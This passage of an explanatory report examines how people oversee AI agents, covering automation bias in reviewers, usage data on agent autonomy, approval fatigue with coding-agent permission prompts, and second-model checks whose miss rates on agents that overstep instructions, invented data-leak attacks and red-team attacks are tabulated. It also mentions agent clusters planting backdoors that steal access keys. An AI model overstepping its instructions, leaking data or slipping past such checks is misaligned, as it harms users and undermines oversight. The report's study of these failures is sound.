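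This is a problem for human approval, but a smaller one than the table suggests. The table counts all errors equally, while a buyer who requires approval is usually worried about one kind. Blocking a good wire transfer leads to a phone call, but sending a bad one may lose the whole sum. If the reviewer in the earlier example also blocks 5% of good transfers, at a cost of $20 each, the stake above which approval saves money rises only from $1,000 to about $1,100. Rejecting a good job candidate can do as much harm as hiring a bad one, so the same reviewer could do much more damage in hiring.

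### Rare errors, haste and loss of skill

The AI tools in most of these experiments made far more errors than a product tested by a careful company would. The Nottingham tool gave wrong suggestions in 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers chose many cases that it got wrong. Frequent errors presumably keep people alert, as they seem to have done for Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Nobody in these studies had to approve thousands of harmless actions in a row, as programmers using coding agents may have to. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how well people review AI output in practice.

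In other respects, these experiments may make reviewers look worse than they would in practice. No patient's care depended on the radiologists' test ratings. Organisations can also plant known errors among the real cases, tell reviewers which ones they missed, and move people who miss too many, which experimenters usually don't do. Laboratory experiments can't show whether organisations actually take these steps.

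Haste may also lead people to accept an AI's mistakes, but giving them more time may not be enough to prevent this. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate and more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated the pattern. In Johnson's experiment, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, but this benefit disappeared when the stakes were higher.

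Over months or years, reviewers could also lose the skill they need to judge the AI's work. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after.

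The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The before and after groups differed in their mix of men and women and in how many patients were sedated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect how much they find. It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of 28 years' experience lost a fifth of their detection rate within three months.

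A larger study has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after the AI was removed didn't differ significantly from their original rate. The results for experienced doctors are consistent with a small loss of skill, but one as large as the Polish study suggests is unlikely. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better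 colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors.

All the doctors in the colonoscopy studies still performed the whole procedure themselves, and the AI only highlighted things on the screen. An employee who used to make payments and now only approves them gets much less practice, so these studies can't rule out a serious loss of skill in that job.

### Review that works better

One objection is that most of these experiments test a poor kind of review, in which a person sees the machine's answer and then agrees or disagrees. Vaccaro and colleagues raise a similar objection, noting that in more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned set parts of the work to people and to AI in advance. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but with so few results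 the difference could be chance.

Better evidence supports having people judge independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from people or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may copy its mistakes, which would remove much of this advantage.

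Independent judgement is expensive, however, because the person has to do much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Suppose that in the wire-transfer example, independent judgement costs $20 more than an ordinary review but catches 90% of errors instead of 50%. The extra $20 is worth paying only for transfers above $2,500. A buyer who follows this logic will use independent judgement for a few large decisions, which also gives each reviewer fewer cases. That seems sensible, although these studies didn't test whether reviewers with fewer cases catch more errors.

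People overseeing an AI clearly need the authority to refuse its recommendations. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) attributes many failures of human oversight to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could refuse any recommendation, and this didn't help because they couldn't tell which ones to refuse. Explanations from the AI don't reliably solve this problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard bad advice even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The same article mentions British child-welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's mistakes, so knowledge of the field may matter more than explanations.

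Dratsch told the RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, that reviewers who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. The film experiments give this some support, as ten-cent stakes raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments that used them. The Nottingham team instead recommends adjusting the AI to miss fewer cancers, even if it raises more false alarms, because readers can dismiss those. But readers took longer on cases with more prompts, averaging 34 seconds on those with four or more and 25 seconds on those with none, and a buyer would have to pay for that time on every case.

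## Usage records: how risk and autonomy go together in deployed agents

Companies that run AI models can observe how much freedom paying customers give to agents doing real work, which experimenters can't. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the company's records to compare how risky agents' actions were with how independently the agents acted. It found few kinds of action that were both risky and highly autonomous. This supports the claim that buyers keep tighter control over riskier uses, though less firmly than it first appears. The study also found that experienced programmers approve fewer actions than new ones, which counts against buyers keeping that control over time.

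The study uses two sets of records. The first comes from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own software. These records cover many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from the same agent, so it judged each tool call (one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) by itself. The second set comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow these sessions from start to finish, but nearly all the work is on software.

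### Risk and autonomy in a million actions

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that the action could do substantial harm. Agents that seemed to be following explicit instructions got low autonomy scores, while those that seemed to be operating independently got high ones. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters it lists as especially risky or especially autonomous:

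| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

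Below the table's top row, autonomy mostly rises as risk falls. This pattern would probably appear even if risk and autonomy were unrelated, because the table leaves out the many clusters that are low on both.

Anthropic also plotted all the clusters together and found that a few were both high-risk and highly autonomous. The small number isn't strong evidence that buyers keep tighter control when more is at stake either, because risky clusters are rare to begin with. If 10% of clusters were high-risk, 20% were highly autonomous and the two were unrelated, only 2% would be both. Evidence of tighter control would have to show that risky clusters are less autonomous than safe ones.

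The riskiest cluster in the table, apparent data theft, probably doesn't show how buyers behave, because Anthropic believes many of these cases were security evaluations. Removing the tests would leave fewer cases in the high-risk, high-autonomy corner, which would support the view that buyers keep tighter control when more is at stake. On the other hand, the cryptocurrency trades have a risk score of 2.2, which seems low for trades that nobody can reverse. Claude may have scored them low because the sums looked small or the trades looked simulated, and Anthropic can't tell whether they were ever executed. If the trades were real and large, they belong much closer to that corner.

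Anthropic warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. Another problem is that Claude scored both risk and autonomy from the same context. If it rated a payment as less risky because a person was supervising it, high-stakes actions under tight control would look like low-stakes ones, and the tighter control that optimists expect at higher stakes would be harder to see.

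An autonomy score doesn't measure how often people approve an agent's actions. An agent that sends a wire transfer as soon as an employee types the instruction could score low, even if nobody checks the account number it fills in. An agent that finds unpaid invoices by itself and waits for approval before paying them could score higher, even though the company has more control over the payment.

Some of the study's other figures come closer to measuring approval. Anthropic estimates that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

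Anthropic regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Its researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a customer's message only because the agent is moderating it.

There may also be human control that Anthropic can't see. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. A single tool call may show no sign of a review done the next morning in the customer's own software. The true share of calls that people oversee could be lower or higher than 73%.

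The 0.8% that appeared irreversible comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample. Not all of these were high-stakes, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. Still, they would make a good test, because a careful buyer should most want to approve actions when it can't undo a mistake. Anthropic doesn't say in its main report how often a person was involved in these calls, and it breaks human involvement down by task complexity rather than risk.

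Software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Sampling by tool call exaggerates software's share, because coding agents make many calls per task. Even so, the study provides little evidence about hospitals, banks or power companies. Uses that combine high risk with high autonomy may be rare because buyers in these fields supervise their agents closely, or because most of them had not yet connected agents to anything important. Anthropic expects uses at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common as agents spread beyond software. Its method would miss the earliest of these, because it leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers.

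### Complex tasks get less human involvement

In a result that seems to contradict the optimists, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Complexity isn't the same as stakes, however. A wire transfer is a simple action that can lose a fortune, while a hobbyist's compiler is very complex but harms nobody if it fails. Anthropic's two explanations also have little to do with stakes. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence.

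The gap still matters for the claim over time, because agents are taking on more complex work. Suppose half of a company's calls belong to minimal-complexity tasks and half to highly complex ones. At Anthropic's rates, a person is involved in 77% of the calls. If complex tasks grow to four fifths of the calls, that share falls to 71%, although the company hasn't changed any of its rules.

Long tasks can also hide high-stakes steps. An agent may take 200 harmless actions and one that deletes a customer database. If the buyer stops reviewing each action because of the 200 harmless ones, the deletion will also run without approval unless the software flags it for review.

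### Programmers approve less and interrupt more

When Anthropic did the study, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Anthropic suggests that people steadily come to trust the agent, and that some of the change comes from users adjusting the settings to their taste. Differences between users may also explain part of it, since the heaviest users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out must have averaged about five a day.

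Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring it and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each action. If that is right, human control has moved down one rung of the ladder.

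At least part of the rise in interruptions may come from users turning off approval prompts. Without a prompt to refuse, a user has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions would become more common even if people watched no more closely than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

People's reasons for interrupting don't suggest that they were watching much for danger. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing damage. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also plays down the rise, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

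Over the same period, the longest stretches of independent work got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users arrived and people went back from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks better models can't be the only cause of the rise, because it was smooth and didn't jump with each new model.

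From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The cost model predicts fewer interventions when errors become rarer, but the study doesn't show whether staff loosened control less on dangerous work than on other work.

Agents can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But it usually stopped for reasons other than checking whether an action was safe. In 35% of cases it stopped to have the user choose between approaches, and in 11% it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting.

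Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell them, are just as doubtful about approving every action.

### Evidence from later in 2026

Later studies support the finding that programmers hand over longer and harder work, but give less support to the idea that experienced users watch more actively. Anthropic's comparison of risk with autonomy still covers only late 2025 and early 2026.

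The best independent check comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers chose to make public. Most of the sessions were with Claude Code, where the 99.9th percentile turn lasted 55 minutes, somewhat longer than Anthropic had found. But users interrupted in only about 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for new users in Anthropic's data, even though people who publish their agent logs are presumably keen early adopters. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it and much less often than Anthropic reported.

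These developers did often object once the agent had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts. This can work well for code, because a programmer can throw away a bad draft before anyone uses it. Objecting afterwards would be useless for wire transfers, because the money would already be gone.

Baumann and colleagues also offer a rare comparison between control and a measured risk. They ran a security scanner on the code that developers committed, meaning the code they saved to the project:

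| Who wrote the committed code | Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.12 |
| The person and the agent together | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 0.47 |

Users interrupted and objected at similar rates in all three kinds of session, so they didn't step in more where the code was less secure. They also kept more of the agent's output when it wrote almost everything (65%, compared with 56% when the work was shared). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the output was better or that users checked it less. The developers may not have known about the flaws, and buyers can't keep tighter control over risks they don't notice.

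Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from a user whom Claude rated an expert on the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This gap appeared in every kind of work and at every level of task value, so differences in the tasks experts chose don't fully explain it.

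The June study suggests that the work was becoming more consequential, though it doesn't score risk. Deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, and mistakes in live systems are often harder to contain than mistakes in a draft. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts bypassed, though the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

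OpenAI's customers have moved in the same direction. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. The share of individual users who had given it a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which makes it hard to check every action.

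Outside coding, the best evidence concerns what agents can do rather than what people let them do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. It rated each tool's stakes using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes occupations. In high-stakes occupations, they usually handled the less dangerous parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. This resembles the caution the optimists expect, although it comes from limits on what agents can do rather than from human approval.

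Finance was the exception, with far more action tools than expected for a field with such high stakes. Public servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 34-fold. Public tools overall grew about 36-fold in the same period, so developers seem to have added payment tools about as fast as other tools. These counts exclude private tools, and download counts don't measure how many buyers let an agent pay without asking.

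## Measuring the shift from assisted to automated work

Programmers are a small part of the workforce, so researchers need a measure that covers every occupation to find out whether people in other jobs are handing work over. The best known is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which Claude does a task with little human involvement, from augmentation, in which Claude helps a person do it. Automation's share of chat use rose in 2025 and then fell back, but more work has since moved to products in which people delegate more. The index doesn't measure how much is at stake in a task or whether a person approves Claude's actions in advance, so it is only indirect evidence about how buyers control risky uses.

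### Five ways of working with Claude

For the first report, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, studied chat conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. They had Claude match each conversation to the closest of nearly 20,000 work tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and sort it into one of five patterns:

| Pattern | Group | Example |
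|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Asking Claude to reformat a document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Pasting in error messages until a program runs |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Drafting a marketing plan together over several rounds |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asking how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asking Claude to check a database query the user wrote |

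They classified 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation.

That result depends heavily on whether feedback loops count as automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts them as augmentation and reports that only 21.3% of 3,364 task-level patterns in the index's data were automation. Feedback loops made up another 32.5%, so counting them as automation, as Anthropic does, would raise the automated share to about 54%.

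Automation in this sense is also different from autonomy. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. None of the five patterns corresponds to prior approval. If a manager asks for a letter to a supplier, reads it carefully and then sends it, the conversation is directive even though the manager approved the letter before it went out.

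### The results so far

These are the index's figures for four of the periods it has covered. The chat shares don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the patterns, which is probably also why the first row differs slightly from the original report.

| Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | Chat: directive only | Company use through the API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
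| December 2024–January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | Not covered |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | About 29–38%, depending on the user's experience | Sharply lower |

The chat figures for February come from a summary, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

The rise up to August 2025 seems to be real. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that directive use had grown across a wide range of occupations. They had changed the version of Claude that classified conversations, so they also reclassified the August conversations with the previous version. Directive use had still grown significantly, but the automated share was 45% instead of 49%.

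This makes the fall after August harder to interpret. Anthropic switched to yet another version of the classifier for the November data and again got 45%. It suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to collaborate more, and says that changing the classifier usually has modest effects. But changing the classifier in August made a four-point difference, as large as the whole fall.

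Company use through the API is much more automated than chat use, partly because software rather than a person often sends the requests. The method may also exaggerate the difference. A chat record contains the whole conversation, but Anthropic can't reliably link API requests to each other, so the classifier would miss a correction that a person made in a later request.

Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) reports that the automated share of API use "decreased sharply" by February 2026. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, attributes this to a shift in how workflows are classified. Another possible reason is that Claude Code, which splits each job into many small requests, had grown to a large share of API traffic. The drop therefore does not show that companies were taking back control.

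*Learning curves* also supports the optimists. According to Business Data Solutions, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had directive conversations 29.4% of the time, compared with 38.1% for newer users. Appel and colleagues also found that countries with more Claude use per person delegated fewer complete tasks, even after controlling for the mix of tasks. Experience with AI doesn't always lead people to hand over more, although experienced Claude Code users do turn off approval more often. But early users may have differed from later ones from the start, and those who gave up on Claude aren't in the data.

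The newest edition of Anthropic's index seems to be the June 2026 report, since Anthropic last updated the index's website that month. The report says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Its main text compares how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5, and does not update the overall split between automation and augmentation. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, a similar agent for office work. About two thirds of the average gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what they produced. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt.

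Someone who moves their blog writing from chat to Claude Code has probably automated it, but the chat series no longer includes those conversations. Work across all products could therefore shift heavily towards automation while the chat series stays flat. The gap between products remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, which suggests that product design, as well as the AI's capability, affects how much people delegate.

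### Software, finance and health

The clearest sector figures are for software. In *AI's impact on software development*, Anthropic (2025) classified 500,000 coding interactions from April 2025. It classed 79% of those in Claude Code as automation, compared with 49% of those in chat.

Within chat, coding was about seven points more automated than other work. The difference came entirely from feedback loops, which were 18 points more common in coding, while directive use was 11 points less common. If feedback loops counted as augmentation, coding in chat would be less automated than other work. Anthropic notes that these loops still require a person, even if the person only pastes in error messages.

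The evidence for finance is thinner. Business and financial tasks made up only about 3% of chat conversations in August 2025, down from 6% in the first report. Among API customers, the share of automated trading and market operations at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, but the tasks in this group include monitoring markets, proposing investments and keeping traders informed. An AI that only proposes a trade is on the lowest rung of the ladder if a trader decides whether to make it. But the API record could look the same if another program places the order automatically, without anyone's approval.

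Automation is even harder to measure in health care. Handa and colleagues found less AI use there than earlier research had predicted. Many of the chats that Anthropic classifies as health care come from people who want advice about their own lives. The chat samples in the early reports also exclude business accounts, so a hospital that bought Claude for its doctors would not appear in them. Even a precise automation figure for health care chats would therefore be little evidence of how hospitals supervise AI.

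The June report comes closest to comparing more and less important work. Users took about 1.5 times as many turns on work tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on those from the worst-paid third. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people stay involved in the most valuable work. The result fits the claim that, across uses, people keep tighter control when more is at stake, but wages are a poor measure of stakes, since marketing managers earn more than paramedics. The extra turns may also only reflect longer tasks.

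### How an average can mislead

Suppose half of all AI use is in coding, where 80% of it is automated, and half is in finance, where 20% is. The overall share is 50%. If coding then grows to 70% of use, the overall share rises to 62%, even though neither field has changed:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

A newspaper could report this as a big shift towards automation, although every bank in the example supervises its AI exactly as before.

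An average can also hide a real change, as with the imaginary company whose approval rate rose from about 46% to about 61% while it relaxed its rules.

Holding the mix of work fixed corrects for this. With use still split evenly between coding and finance, the overall automated share would stay at 50%. If the imaginary company had kept its original mix of low- and high-stakes work, its approval rate would have fallen to about 22%. This correction only works if the categories are narrow enough. "Finance" includes both summarising an earnings call and sending a wire transfer, so a bank could raise the automated share for finance by automating thousands more summaries while still approving every transfer.

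The decline in coding's share of chats probably explains little of the fall in chat automation after August 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from about 37% to 34% of chats between August and November. If coding was still seven percentage points more automated than other work, this would have lowered the overall automation rate by only about 0.2 points, but the rate fell by four.

### A measure from outside Anthropic

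Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used "skill" files published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rather than an AI company's records. People write these files to give an agent instructions for a job they want it to do repeatedly. Lee and colleagues compared the descriptions in about 888,000 skill files with nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks, and scored 748 occupations by how similar their tasks were to the files.

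Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. The bottom 20 also included dermatologists, dentists, roofers, bartenders and bicycle repairers. The low scores mostly reflect work done by hand, so they are weak evidence that people keep agents away from dangerous work.

A better sign of caution is that occupations requiring at least a master's degree scored lower than others for which AI tools were equally useful, and the gap grew with pay. This group includes many regulated professions, such as medicine and law. Lee and colleagues think the work may be hard to specify in advance, or the professionals may have enough discretion to put off automating it. They would need several years of data to tell which. Hospitals and banks are also unlikely to publish their agents' instructions, so the scores may understate how much work they automate.

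Like the index, these findings show software far ahead. Across all occupations, though, the scores were only weakly correlated with Claude use (0.26) and more strongly with a measure of what AI could learn to do (0.56). The scores can't confirm or refute the index's trend, because they cover a single date and don't separate automation from augmentation. OpenAI's records of its Codex agent are more useful for the trend, at least in software, and show people handing over longer tasks during 2026.

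The link with capability weakens the optimists' case. If people mainly delegate what AI can do, some of the human involvement in today's figures exists because AI can't yet finish the job. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had AI models rate almost 19,000 tasks and found that agents could do substantial parts of about half of them but could complete only 2.4% without a human step. Most of the jobs with the largest shares of fully delegable tasks were clerical, such as typing and data entry. If these ratings are right, people currently stay involved in nearly all work whether or not they are cautious. The figures can show whether caution keeps people involved only once agents can complete the riskier tasks alone.

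### What happens after the conversation

Handa and colleagues point out that they can't observe what people do with Claude's output. A user may check the facts or rewrite the text outside the chat window, so output from a conversation that counts as automated may still get a thorough human review. Conversely, someone may spend an hour discussing a spreadsheet with Claude, which counts as augmentation, and then use it for the company's accounts without testing it.

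Reviewing agents' work afterwards has limits, however. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, but as others catch up, it will become less reasonable to assume that somebody reads an automated task's output.

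The automated share is also a poor measure of how high-stakes work is handled when most of the automated tasks are harmless. In the first report, most directive conversations produced writing and other content, such as business emails, and some were geometry homework. Suppose a company's AI handles 10,000 tasks, 100 of which could cause a serious loss. If the company automates everything except those 100, its automated share is 99%, yet a person still approves every dangerous action. If it automates those 100 too, the share rises by only one point, which is less than the error that changing the classifier can introduce.

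To test the claim over time, researchers would need to follow the same buyers for several years and record how often a person had to approve actions of a given size and kind. For example, they could track supplier payments above $50,000 at 200 companies from 2026 to 2030. They would need to count payments made by hand as well as those prepared by agents, so that a company's first use of AI didn't look like an increase in human control. They would also need to record which approvals the law required and how often reviewers caught errors planted as a test. If approval fell from 95% of agent-prepared payments to 40% while the law stayed the same, the claim would be false for those payments. AI companies can't produce this record from their own logs, because approval often happens in the customer's software. The buyers' payment systems would be a better source, since they can record who approved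 each transfer and when.

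## Programmers who switch off permission prompts

AI companies generally can't see their customers' approvals, but coding agents are a partial exception. They ask for permission inside the AI company's own product, so the company can count how often people say yes. Programmers also adopted agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used coding agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026. Few laws prescribe how programmers must supervise agents, so programmers or their employers mostly decide for themselves. If buyers keep tighter control over riskier actions even when no law requires it, that pattern should appear among programmers.

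### What the agent asks

In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The programmer sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command.

A programmer may not learn much from the command in a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

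Coding tools offer several ways to reduce the number of prompts:

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run a command |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | The programmer allows or refuses it |
| Saved rules | It runs without a prompt if the programmer has already allowed that kind of command |
| Sandbox | It runs without a prompt inside a closed-off environment |
| Automatic check | A second AI model allows or blocks it |
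| Bypass | It runs |

Only manual approval is prior approval in the sense used so far. The other settings amount to monitoring if the programmer watches the agent work, and to full autonomy if nobody does.

Unlike the rest, the sandbox lowers the stakes. An agent that can't reach anything valuable can't do much damage, so removing the prompts adds little risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The handbook recommends bypass mode only on isolated, disposable machines, where an agent can also do little damage.

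### Approving without reading

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when asked to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a programmer who checks each one carefully will still approve 97%. Anthropic adds that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

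Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore made the testers much worse, but they missed most of the commands even at the start.

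Anthropic's testers had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. When asked about each action separately, they refused 60% of those that overreached, more than four times the share that the testers refused. Having fewer requests to read may have helped, though the tasks were also different.

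Many programmers have switched off the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers nearly all of these users' rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners and found that 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. These answers fit the rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users.

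### A second AI in place of the person

Anthropic built auto mode to reduce approval fatigue. A second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run, while harmless ones, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. It checks what each action would do and whether the user asked for it. If a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), the check should stop it from deleting the shared copies, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent then usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user.

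Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say they told its checking model to be more lenient when the security stakes are lower and more cautious when they are higher. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once.

Both products build the claim across uses into their software by setting the level of control over an action according to the stakes. But an AI does most of the controlling, and the agent can often respond to a block without involving a person, so people approve fewer actions even when the stakes are high. This fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer automatic stops to constant approval, much better than the view of optimists who expect a person to keep approving dangerous actions.

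How good the check is depends on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Missed by the check | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic improved the check | 7% | Not measured |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | 86% |

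The 17% is the most realistic of these figures, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate.

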